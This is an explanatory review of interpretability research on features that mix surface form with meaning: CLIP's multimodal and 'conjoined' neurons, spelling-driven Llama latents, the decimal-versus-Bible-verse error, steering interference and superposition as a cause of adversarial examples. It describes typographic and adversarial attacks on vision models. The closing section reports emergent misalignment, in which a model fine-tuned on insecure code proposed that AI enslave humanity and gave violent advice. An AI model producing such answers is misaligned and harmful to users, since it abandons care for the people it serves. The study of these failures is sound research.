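A direction has no effect if no later component reads it, and other connections can outweigh even a strong connection to the output. The one-layer model that Turner and colleagues studied can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other paths through the model lower the score for "utions", and the model predicts "E" because every path gives it a fairly high score. Many other connections have little effect. When Turner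 and colleagues removed the least effective 70 per cent, the model's loss rose by only about 0.01, compared with about 3.3 at the end of training.

These are averages over ordinary text, and false connections may matter more on unusual prompts. Olah, Turner and Conerly mention the hypothesis that such connections help cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a network fail.

A latent firing in both domains is therefore weak evidence that one domain affects the other. For example, a latent might fire on both decimal numbers such as "3.16" and Bible verses such as "John 3:16", and make a closing bracket more likely. It would change the output in both cases, but it would not make the network more likely to produce scripture after a decimal number.

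## Do real networks have features that mix surface form with meaning?

Researchers have found many units that respond both to a surface pattern and to a meaning. But in most well-documented cases, a concept or a spelling connects the things that activate the unit, so few of these units are clearly accidental mixtures. The earliest detailed evidence comes from CLIP, a model for matching images with text that OpenAI announced in 2021.

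### A thing and its written name

CLIP consists of one network for images and another for text. During training on pictures and captions from the internet, they learn to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vector of each label in a list and picks the label with the highest cosine similarity.

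*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined individual neurons near the end of the image network. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, real spiders and a picture of the word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". By contrast, a neuron for people in InceptionV1, the older classifier with the cat-and-car neuron, responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or written text.

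Goh and colleagues sorted a sample of 50 CLIP neurons by hand. They judged 76 per cent interpretable, 18 per cent polysemantic and 6 per cent uninterpretable. The sample is small, and their 95 per cent confidence interval for the interpretable share runs from 64 to 88 per cent. The result also depends on how broad a theme can be and still count as a single interpretation.

The training task explains why a neuron would respond to both a spider and its name. A photograph of a spider and a poster with the word "spider" on it are both likely to have captions about spiders, so training pushes the image network to give them similar vectors. Goh and colleagues argue more generally that networks trained on text tend to learn broad topics, and that the image network needs visual counterparts of those topics for its vectors to match the captions. On this account, the spider neuron represents one concept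 in two media rather than an accidental pairing.

Other pairings reflect associations in the training data. For example, CLIP has a neuron for immigration that responds to Latin America and a neuron for terrorism that responds to the Middle East. The subjects in each pair are distinct, but they may share a neuron because people often mention them together, rather than because the network lacks room to represent them separately.

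### Errors caused by written words

A network that treats a thing and its name alike can mistake one for the other. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent. OpenAI described a finance neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and reported that forcing this neuron to fire could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Such manipulations are called typographic attacks. The altered meerkat picture contains both a meerkat and the word "iPod", and the task allows only one label, so the result doesn't prove that CLIP cannot tell an animal from a music player.

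The weakness persists in CLIP and similar models, but some later systems largely avoid it. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, collected 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. Across 99 models that match images with labels as CLIP does, the visible word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The team also tested models that answer questions about images in text. A selection of the results, in per cent correct, shows how widely models differ:

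| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 97.8 | 36.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the two CLIP models matched about two thirds of the photographs to the written word instead of the object. The three LLaVA models all use CLIP ViT-L-14-336 to process the image and then pass the result to a language model. CLIP alone lost 65 points, whereas the largest LLaVA model lost 14. The image network must therefore have kept much of the information needed to distinguish the object from the word, even though CLIP's own comparison with the labels failed to use it. A larger language model does not always help, since Gemma 3 lost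 47 points with 12 billion parameters and 39 with 4 billion.

Accuracy also depends on the training data. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten versions of one CLIP architecture trained on different datasets, and accuracy with the word visible ranged from 68 to 92 per cent.

When text in an image misleads a model, most of the errors come from the text's meaning. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 600 images with misleading text. Average accuracy was 57 per cent, compared with 89 per cent on the original images. Blurring, rotating or otherwise restyling the text raised accuracy only to 65 per cent, while changing or removing its meaning raised it to 87 per cent. The comparison doesn't fully separate meaning from appearance, because the second group of changes included deleting the text and painting over it. Still, if the shapes of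 the letters had caused most of the errors, restyling them should have helped more.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the errors in CLIP models built from attention layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which gather information from different parts of the image in parallel. The team trained a separate encoder, similar to an SAE's, for the output of each head. Some latents fired on groups of images that looked alike, such as Siamese cats. Others fired on images with nothing in common except similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Most of the heads they examined had mainly one kind of latent or the other.

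They then reduced the reading heads' attention to the image patches. This improved accuracy on images with misleading text by up to 46.9 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1 per cent. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar change to the image networks of several larger vision-language models also improved those models' answers.

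These results suggest that the models process written words and pictured objects largely separately before combining the outputs. A head that responds to the written word "goose" and a head that responds to a picture of a goose can both move the image's vector towards the same label, without any neuron that accidentally mixes two subjects. The separate dictionaries are weaker evidence for this than the intervention, because an encoder that receives only one head's output cannot learn a latent that spans several heads. The models also differ from the convolutional network in which Goh and colleagues found the spider neuron, so the results do not show how that neuron works.

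### Neurons joined by spelling

Some CLIP neurons are better candidates for accidental mixtures. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. A neuron for angels also responds to "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. Spelling connects "angel" with "Los Angeles", and geography connects Los Angeles with California, so the neuron links angels with California even though the two have no meaning in common.

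Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined". The concepts resemble each other superficially in one form, usually the written one in these examples, but the neuron responds to each concept in other forms too. Goh and colleagues suggest that the overlap may be left over from early training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart. The words may also remain hard to distinguish in some images, such as those with very large lettering. Or storing similar-looking words together may make superposition more efficient. They do not rule out coincidence. Each concept has many visual and written forms, so some unrelated concepts that share a neuron will resemble each other in at least one form by chance.

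Spelling also influences CLIP's image vectors as a whole. When Goh and colleagues compared pictures of single words, the nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs". "Xbox" was close to both "Nintendo" and "Lightbox". In an ordinary set of word vectors, the nearest neighbours of "France" were countries such as Austria and Belgium. CLIP stores some of this spelling information separately, in neurons that respond to letter patterns such as "-ing". When the researchers excluded these neurons, word arithmetic such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" worked in some cases.

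### Latents that follow letters in Llama

Language models receive tokens instead of pictures of words, but some of their latents also respond to spelling. One latent in layer 29 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B fires on both "coffee" and "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, and it continued with "coffin". When they steered strongly against the latent, the model wrote "casket" instead.

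The steered model still described a burial, so the latent seems to promote the letters "coff" rather than the idea of a coffin. If that is right, strengthening it in a text about coffee would make words beginning with "coff" more likely, but not necessarily mentions of death or funerals. The experiment also doesn't measure how much the latent normally contributes, because a steering coefficient of −20 doesn't just silence the latent but pushes the activations in the opposite direction.

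Making a particular spelling more likely can still change the subject of an answer. A latent in layer 18 labelled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" also fires on "morsel" and "morals". When Ronge and colleagues asked Llama to complete a sentence about a country in North Africa, it named Algeria. When they strengthened the latent, the model named Morocco and went on to describe Rabat and Casablanca. On a prompt that began "My day starts", strengthening the same latent produced repeated references to the morning and none to Morocco. The latent made words containing "mor" more likely, and the context determined which one appeared.

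The latent for exposure to hazards, which also fires on photographic exposure, is harder to explain by spelling alone. Steering against it on a prompt about camera settings removed the word "exposure", and the model wrote about how a picture looks. On a prompt about chemical experiments, the normal answer began with advice to wear protective glasses, while the steered answer gave advice on pouring and mixing chemicals. The advice about glasses did not use the word "exposure", so the latent may carry some information about danger as well as the word itself. One pair of answers cannot establish this, because strong steering can change what the model writes about for many reasons.

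Other latents respond to a phrase or a concept more than to a spelling. One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fires after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including on "cup of poison", but does not fire on "coffee" alone. Another coffee latent in the same layer responds to passages in English, German and Japanese, and shared letters could not explain its response to Japanese. Strengthening this latent made the model name coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink.

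Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to warn readers against generalising from well-behaved latents. They state that they lacked the resources for a representative study of the dictionaries, which contain 32,768 latents for each of 32 layers, or more than a million in all. The examples show that latents of this kind exist in Llama, but not how common they are.

### How many latents ignore the sense of a word?

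Counting mixed latents requires a rule for deciding when two inputs have different meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa used sentences in which people had already marked the sense of each word. To compare the effect of a shared word with that of a shared meaning, they calculated a ratio:

R = (S_word − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither)

Here each S is the average overlap in neuron activity between sentences that share only a word, only a meaning, both or neither. Sentences that share only a meaning must use synonyms, and the marked sentences contained suitable ones for 251 of the 407 words. A positive R means that a shared word increases the overlap more than a shared meaning does. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which suggests that the word's form matters less as the model computes the word's meaning. R stayed positive in every layer of all nine models.

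Ait Hou and Hwa then counted latents in SAEs for GPT-2. A latent counted as active for a word if it fired in more than 30 per cent of the sentences for at least one of its two senses. It counted as blind to the senses if it fired for both and its average activation differed by less than half a standard deviation. They applied the same rule to dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. The table gives the sense-blind share of active latents:

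| GPT-2 layer | 32,000 latents | 128,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

The range of 18 to 32 per cent for GPT-2 comes from the smaller dictionary. In layer 8, this means that about three of the 19 latents active for a typical word are sense-blind, so most of the active latents either distinguish the senses or fire for only one of them. The percentages are approximate because, with an average of ten sentences per sense, chance differences can easily move a latent across the half-deviation limit.

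The larger dictionary had the higher share in four of the five layers, so a shortage of latents is an unlikely cause. The result makes more sense if GPT-2 represents the word "bank" before it distinguishes between the word's meanings. The activations would then contain a component common to both senses, which one latent could reconstruct efficiently. That latent would represent a single property, the word's form. A larger dictionary would still need to reconstruct the shared component, and splitting it by sense would not help.

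Standard measures of polysemanticity classify inputs by meaning, so they can make a response to a word's form look like a mixture of concepts. Suppose a neuron fires only on the word "bank", and a researcher tests it with five sentences about money and five about rivers. Of the 45 possible pairs of sentences, 25 combine money with rivers. A measure based on these pairs would count more than half of them as evidence of polysemanticity, although the neuron responds to only one word. In the data that Ait Hou and Hwa used, about 57 per cent of the input pairs that activated an apparently polysemantic neuron shared a word form. They had chosen sentences with ambiguous words, so this is not an estimate for ordinary text.

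Information about word form also occupies a small part of the activation space. Ait Hou and Hwa estimated its main directions by comparing each word's activations with those of its synonyms. Removing 20 of these directions, less than 1 per cent of the dimensions, reduced R by 37 per cent in GPT-2 and 51 per cent in Pythia-1B. Removing 50 reversed the result, so that a shared meaning increased the overlap more than a shared word did. Scattered, accidental mixtures probably would not disappear so easily.

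Latent 5132 is a poor example of a word-form latent, even though it fires similarly on both senses of 232 words. It fires on nearly half of all inputs, and the 232 words include "foot", "church" and "cell", which are not spelled alike.

Latents for word forms can explain links between subjects that share vocabulary, such as finance and rivers. They can explain how a decimal number leads to scripture only if the two inputs share a written pattern, such as the digits in "3.16" and "John 3:16".

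### One latent, two labels

Some features seem to mix surface form with meaning because of how they are labelled. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, lists two automatically generated descriptions of latent 74691 in a dictionary for layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The one generated by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is "lists and sequences". The one generated by OpenAI's o4-mini is that the latent responds to Bible-style verse references, specifically to numbers and to the colons between chapter and verse.

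A latent that detects numbers separated by colons could plausibly receive either label, because a chapter and verse number is itself a short sequence. The two descriptions therefore don't establish that the latent connects lists with scripture. The two language models also used different labelling procedures, so they may have had different evidence. The tokens that the latent promotes most don't resolve the question, since they include "JFactory", "Primitive" and "disconnected", which suggest neither lists nor the Bible.

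A latent can also respond to a mixture that its label doesn't mention. In the Llama dictionaries that Ronge and colleagues used, the label of a latent in layer 1 mentions both coffee and coffins, but a latent in layer 29 that fires on both words is labelled "references to coffee". A researcher would need to compare latent 74691's activity on Bible references, clock times such as "3:16", decimal numbers and ordinary lists to find out whether it is mixed. If it fired as strongly on clock times as on Bible references, and not on lists without colons, the supposed connection between lists and scripture would exist only in the labels.

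## What happens when such features are switched off or strengthened?

In several experiments, switching off or strengthening units associated with one subject changed a network's answers about another. The best-known case involves decimal numbers and the Bible. These experiments show that a unit can affect the output, but they don't always show that it connects the two subjects when the network runs normally.

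### Decimal numbers and Bible verses

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model trained to follow instructions, often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. In October 2024, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, looked for the cause with a tool that shows a model's active neurons, describes each one and lets the user switch them off. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Monitor* that neurons whose descriptions mention Bible verses seemed to contribute to the error.

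The descriptions come from a database that covers every neuron in the model. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write them and found them similar in quality to a human expert's on automated measures. Like the labels of SAE latents, the descriptions are guesses based on the text that activates each neuron.

A link between decimals and Bible verses could plausibly cause this mistake. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so a model that treated the decimals as chapter and verse would put them in the wrong order. To test the link, Meng and colleagues gave the model 1,280 comparisons and set different groups of neurons to zero:

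| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 500 neurons described as responding to Bible verses | 76% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |

Switching off the 500 neurons, about 0.1 per cent of those in the model, produced roughly 270 more correct answers. With this many comparisons, chance would usually change the score by only one or two percentage points. The report gives the accuracy for a combined set of neurons as 0.79 in its table and 77 per cent in its text, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion. More than half of the original errors remained with the biblical neurons off, so these neurons are at most part of the cause.

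The experiment doesn't establish that the model confused decimals with scripture. Meng and colleagues suggested that too many active concepts might distract the model, in which case switching off some of them would help regardless of their subject. The neurons might also be polysemantic and affect the comparison through something their descriptions leave out. The improvement might also be due to overfitting and not carry over to other comparisons.

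If the neurons are polysemantic, one that responds to both scripture and decimals might contribute to the error only through its response to digits. Its description would then mention the Bible only because Bible verses activate it most strongly.

The control with random neurons doesn't rule out distraction, because many of those neurons probably contribute little to this kind of prompt. A better control would be 500 neurons that are just as active during the comparison but unrelated to the Bible. It would also help to separate the comparisons by whether verse order gives the right answer. Verse order gives the wrong answer for 9.8 and 9.11 but the right one for 9.11 and 9.12. If the model relies on verse order, switching off the biblical neurons should help with the first pair but not the second. If the neurons merely distract the model, switching them off should also reduce any errors on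 the second pair.

### The layout of the question

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, later traced the same error to the prompt's layout. Sandoval reported that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct always answered wrongly when "Q:" and "A:" marked the question and answer, and always correctly with a plainer layout. Both prompts contained the same numbers, so the numbers' resemblance to Bible verses cannot explain the difference by itself. The layout might still affect how strongly the biblical neurons influence the answer.

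Sandoval ran the model on the failing layout but replaced the output of the attention heads in layer 10 with their output on the working layout. The model then answered correctly, and the opposite replacement produced the error. Replacing the output in layer 9 or 11 did not correct the error. Sandoval also tried, without success, to steer eight neurons that seemed more active on the failing layout. Most of them had nearly the same activation on both layouts.

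The two layouts also activated many of the same latents, including 16 of the 20 that Sandoval compared for each layout in layer 10. Some of these were about 1.5 times as active when the model failed. Sandoval concluded that the error comes from shared components being active at different strengths. If so, a latent can contribute to both the right and the wrong answer, and removing it may damage both.

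However, the evidence is weak. Sandoval repeated the main tests 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the model always chooses its most likely token, so the repetitions add almost no information. Only two of the five pairs of numbers tested produced the error, and the replacement corrected only one of these. The paper also presents the "Q:" and "A:" layout as the failing prompt in one place and as the working prompt in another. It reports error rates of 85 and 95 per cent from ten runs per model, but ten runs can only give multiples of 10 per cent.

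The attention heads' output in layer 10 carries information from earlier layers, so replacing all of it can undo a mistake that arose earlier. Even a reliable correction there would therefore not mean that the error began in that layer. The error may also arise without any biblical association. Sandoval cites evidence from Levy and Geva (2025) that language models represent numbers as strings of digits instead of single quantities. A model that treated the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers would judge 11 larger than 8 and make the same mistake.

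### Steering along an overlapping direction

Gong and colleagues strengthened latents instead of switching neurons off. They found that steering along one latent moves the predictions towards an unrelated subject, and moves them further when the directions overlap more. This finding depends on how they decided which latents were unrelated.

Gong and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, to describe each latent, and another model to convert the descriptions into vectors. They counted two latents as unrelated if the cosine similarity of these vectors was below a limit, and they repeated the experiment with four limits, from 0.40 down to 0.15. They measured interference separately, as the cosine similarity between the directions that the two latents write. An "unrelated but interfering" pair therefore has different descriptions but overlapping directions.

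The team sampled 480 target latents from GPT-2 Small and 180 from Pythia-70M, along with about 15 interfering latents for each. They sorted the pairs into five bands according to overlap, from 0–0.1 to 0.4–1.0. Their main score for how far steering moved the predictions towards the target's subject was

c = Σₜ P(t) · maxₛ cos(Eₜ, Eₛ)

Here P(t) is the probability that the next token is t, s is one of the tokens that activate the target most strongly, and E is a token's vector. A token therefore adds to the score if it resembles one of the target's tokens, even if it is not one of them. The effect of steering is the relative change in c.

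The relation between overlap and effect held under all four limits. It also held when the researchers adjusted for similarity between the descriptions, so slightly related labels probably don't explain the whole pattern. GPT-2 Small may have been less sensitive than Pythia-70M because it is deeper, so the effect can weaken across more later layers. But Gemma 2 2B is deeper still and showed a larger effect than GPT-2 Small by this measure.

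Some dependence on overlap follows from the geometry. If a latent has an overlap of 0.4 with the target, steering along it at strength 20 adds 8 along the target's direction. The experiment shows that later layers do not entirely cancel this component. It does not show that ordinary text ever activates the interfering latent strongly enough to matter.

The reported effects are also close to a best case. For each sentence, Gong and colleagues tried strengths from −20 to 20 and recorded the one that moved the score most towards the target. Selecting the best strength probably raised the results for random latents too, so it doesn't explain why greater overlap helped, but it makes the size of the effect a poor guide to what happens without steering. Because the range includes negative strengths, some successful trials may have subtracted the interfering direction instead of adding it.

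Large overlaps were rare. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 86 per cent of pairs had an overlap below 0.1. Random directions in a space of 512 dimensions, the width of that model's residual stream, typically overlap by only 0.04, so an overlap of 0.4 probably has a cause other than limited space, one that the descriptions may leave out. For example, two latents with very different labels could respond to the same words or belong to the same contexts.

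#### A stronger effect that did not depend on overlap

In another experiment, Gong and colleagues took their steering directions from gradients, which measure how small changes in a layer's activations affect a token. They used tokens that strongly activated the interfering latents. The effects were about ten times as large as before but hardly depended on overlap.

Steering with the target's own gradient was less effective than steering with gradients from the supposedly unrelated latents. If overlap with the target explained the effect, the target's own gradient should have worked best. Gong and colleagues suggested that gradients are not tied to the overlaps measured in the SAE, and that the SAE's latents may be somewhat arbitrary. Either way, the strongest effects in the study are not evidence that steering works through overlapping latents.

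The team also tested whether interference found in the two small models carried over to larger Llama and Gemma models. Text associated with an overlapping latent sometimes made the target subject more likely, but the effect varied between subjects and models.

Greater overlap did not reliably make the text more effective. In six of the 15 main comparisons (three subjects in each of five models), text from low-overlap latents did better than text from high-overlap latents. Among the three larger models, high-overlap text did better in seven of nine comparisons, but in four of these the difference was only about one percentage point. For some other subjects, the researchers found no clear transfer.

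#### Hidden associations between the pairs

Some overlaps recurred across the small models. For example, Gong and colleagues found an overlap between locations and programming-language data types in more than two models. This recurrence is evidence that random starting weights are not the only cause of polysemanticity.

To look for an explanation, Gong and colleagues collected 459,229 shared pairs with an overlap above 0.4 and a description similarity below 0.2. They asked two language models whether each pair had a less obvious association, such as a common setting or a causal relation. At least one of them found a plausible association in 27.7 per cent of the pairs. The total number of pairs is less informative than it seems. A single dictionary of 32,768 latents contains more than 500 million possible pairs, so some matches between the two small models could easily arise by chance.

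The researchers then matched each of 3,800 overlapping pairs with another pair that had the same description similarity but much less overlap. GPT-5-mini chose the high-overlap pair as more related 64.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If it recognised every real relation and guessed otherwise, about 29 per cent of the high-overlap pairs would have a recognisable relation.

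The true share could be higher because language models may miss indirect relations. One pair connected Beethoven with frustration and suffering. Both language models rejected the association, but Gong and colleagues pointed out that writers often discuss the composer's deafness. So although neither the descriptions nor the language models revealed a connection in the remaining pairs, not all of these pairs are accidental mixtures.

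### Adversarial examples

Image classifiers offer another test of whether overlap can connect unrelated subjects. An adversarial example usually fools a network with changes so slight that a person would still classify the input correctly. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy model became more vulnerable to such inputs as it stored more features per dimension, but they hesitated to claim that superposition causes this vulnerability in practice.

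In ordinary use, some overlaps raise a feature's reading and others lower it, so much of the interference cancels. As a result, 100 random features in 4,096 dimensions typically change another feature's reading by only about 0.16. If all 100 overlaps were positive, they would change the reading by about 1.25, eight times as much. Natural inputs would almost never contain such a combination, but someone looking for a weakness could find one that does.

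In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this explanation in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models on data of varying sparsity, which changed how many features each model stored. They then altered each input by 10 per cent of the average input's length and measured how much the reconstruction error grew.

Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. In a version of the experiment that followed Elhage and colleagues' original attack, the correlation was about 0.99. But vulnerability dipped when models stored features in pairs of opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Sparsity affected both how the models stored features and the data used to test them. Gorton and Lewis argued that the effect on the test data should have made the sparser models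 look less vulnerable, because fewer of their outputs are active and can pass on a disturbance.

They also tested the relationship in the other direction by training models on a mixture of normal and altered inputs. This adversarial training made the models more resistant to altered inputs and reduced the number of features they stored per dimension. When the researchers closely compared an ordinary model with a resistant one, average interference was about twice as strong in the ordinary model.

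#### Evidence from a real image classifier

Gorton and Lewis could not measure or control superposition directly in ResNet18, an image classifier, because nobody knows the full list of features in a real network. Instead, they trained SAEs on the activations of ResNet18 versions that had received different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more resistant networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpreted the lower error as a sign of less superposition and said they knew of no other explanation.

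They also counted the active latents on normal and altered images. In the last stage of the network, a normal image activated an average of 126 latents. A strong attack, which adjusts the image repeatedly, raised the average to 351, but a simpler attack raised it only to 128. The increase to 351 fits the idea that an attack activates many interfering features. It could also mean that the SAE, which was trained on ordinary images, needs more latents to describe unfamiliar activations.

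In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied the directions a classifier uses for its classes, which avoided the need for an SAE. They began with a small network whose correct answer they could calculate after any change to the input. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts to fool it succeeded without also changing the correct answer. When the classes had to share dimensions, successful attacks closely matched the changes the researchers had calculated from the overlaps between class directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about zero for random changes.

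These experiments also help explain why an attack on one network often works on another. When the input features were independent, separately trained models arranged the classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data led the models to nearly the same arrangement, 98 per cent transferred. Correlations in the data can therefore produce the same overlap in different models, which may explain the recurring pairs that Gong and colleagues found.

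Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer near the end of larger image classifiers. In one example, an attack that made a classifier mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. For classifiers with ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

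The strong correlation partly follows from the design. When ten classes share two dimensions, almost any change that moves an image from "truck" to "car" must also affect the scores of the other classes. The correlation therefore shows which classes an attack disturbs, but does not measure how much of the network's vulnerability comes from overlap. The narrow layer also reduced accuracy on normal images from 89 to 59 per cent. A different type of network showed the same increase in overlap with steadier accuracy, so lower accuracy probably does not explain the trend.

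Having too few dimensions can cause problems even without an artificially narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay in a classifier with 384 dimensions until its activations effectively used six of them, down from 29. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

This result weakens the evidence from ResNet18. Activations that use fewer dimensions are usually easier for an SAE to reconstruct, but in these classifiers they had more interference. If adversarial training also reduces the number of dimensions that ResNet18 uses, its lower reconstruction error does not necessarily mean that its features overlap less.

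#### Other causes of adversarial examples

Superposition is one of several explanations for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that networks rely on patterns that people hardly notice but that help classify images. Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network would misclassify them, gave them the mistaken labels and trained a new network on the result. The new network performed well on normal images, so the alterations must have contained useful information about the classes.

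Gorton and Lewis replied that an attack could combine many useful features that interfere with its target. Both explanations may be partly right. A faint texture could be real evidence for one class and also raise the score of another because their directions overlap.

Stevinson and colleagues concluded that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis considered it a major factor and possibly the main one, but acknowledged that they could not measure how much it contributes in real networks. Even if they are right, adversarial examples come from searching for an unusual combination of features, so they are weaker evidence that an ordinary input, such as a decimal number, would activate features for an unrelated subject. The overlapping classes in the image classifiers were also often related, with "cat" closer to "dog", for example.

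### Objects that share neurons in CLIP

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) used shared neurons to predict which ordinary objects would make CLIP misclassify an image (*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*). They first had to find out what each neuron contributes to the image's final vector. Its direct contribution was uninformative because it was almost the same for every image. Switching the neuron off was not informative either, because other neurons often compensated.

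They therefore calculated the part of a neuron's output that passes through later attention heads to the final vector, which they called its second-order effect:

effect = Σₕ Σᵢ pᵢ aₕᵢ vₕ

Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation at image patch i, and aₕᵢ is the attention from a later head h to that patch. The vector vₕ is the direction in which the head passes on the neuron's output. Only pᵢ and aₕᵢ depend on the image.

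To check that this route matters, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all neurons in one late layer with their averages, and CLIP's accuracy on a standard set of photographs fell to 29.6 per cent. When they instead replaced the neurons' activations with their averages and let the later layers respond, accuracy fell only to 52.3 per cent. The smaller loss is consistent with the rest of the network compensating. It is also a better measure of how much CLIP depends on these neurons, because the second-order calculation removes one route and leaves the others unchanged.

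Each neuron's second-order effect was important for fewer than 2 per cent of images. It also pointed in roughly the same direction each time, so the researchers could describe that direction with a short list of words or phrases from CLIP's text network. The list for one neuron included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images it affected most showed both cars and boats.

Some of the neurons that Gandelsman and colleagues give as examples may respond to broad themes that cross the boundaries between classes, much like CLIP's neuron for spiders and Spider-Man, although the researchers described the concepts that share a neuron as often unrelated. One example combines motorhomes, yachts and convertible cars, which are all vehicles, and its descriptions also mention a stretch limousine, which suggests a theme of luxury or leisure. Another combines a wooden sled, a cutting board,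 woodworking and cedar.

The team then generated images that contained one class of object together with other things that shared neurons with a different class. They excluded the second class itself. For comparison, they chose the additional things using random neurons, the neurons' full effects after an ablation, or words that CLIP considered similar to the difference between the classes. The table gives the average number of images out of 100 that CLIP assigned to the wrong class:

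| Correct class and mistaken class | Random neurons | Full effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, car | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog, deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird, frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship, truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship, car | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Second-order effects gave the best result for every pair of classes, although CLIP still classified most of the images correctly. The advantage was clearest for dogs and deer. For birds and frogs, the results varied so much over three repetitions that the advantage over similar words may be due to chance.

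The comparison with similar words shows that the neurons provided information beyond obvious resemblance to the mistaken class. But the additional objects may have changed CLIP's answer in several ways, including through associations learned from captions. Gandelsman and colleagues also left out of their calculation the neurons' effects on each other and on where later heads attend. Researchers could test whether the shared neurons caused the mistakes by switching off those neurons on the misclassified images and checking whether CLIP recognised the original object again.

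## Can fine-tuning on one subject change behaviour on another through overlapping features?

Fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can change how it answers questions that have nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The original model rarely wrote such code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80 per cent of the time. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original. Some answers proposed that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity, and others gave harmful or violent advice.

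The effect also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It is still unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another, according to an English summary from Nature Asia. One proposed explanation is gradient spillover, in which training aimed at one feature also strengthens another feature whose direction overlaps with it.

### Gradient spillover

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, derive the effect in two steps. If fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a feature i with direction dᵢ, the activation vector h changes by roughly

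Δh ≈ α dᵢ

where α sets the size of the change. The reading of another feature j, with direction dⱼ, then changes by

Δfⱼ = dⱼ · Δh ≈ α (dⱼ · dᵢ)

If the directions have length one, the product in brackets is their cosine similarity. Training therefore strengthens features that overlap positively with feature i, weakens those that overlap negatively, and does not change those at right angles to it.

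For example, suppose the direction for insecure code is (1, 0) and the direction for toxic language is (0.3, 0.95). If fine-tuning shifts the activations by 5 along the first direction, the reading for toxic language rises by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, even if the training data contain no toxic language. With a chance-level overlap of 0.016, the reading would rise by only 0.08. A later component with a threshold of 1 would respond to the rise of 1.5 but not to the rise of 0.08.

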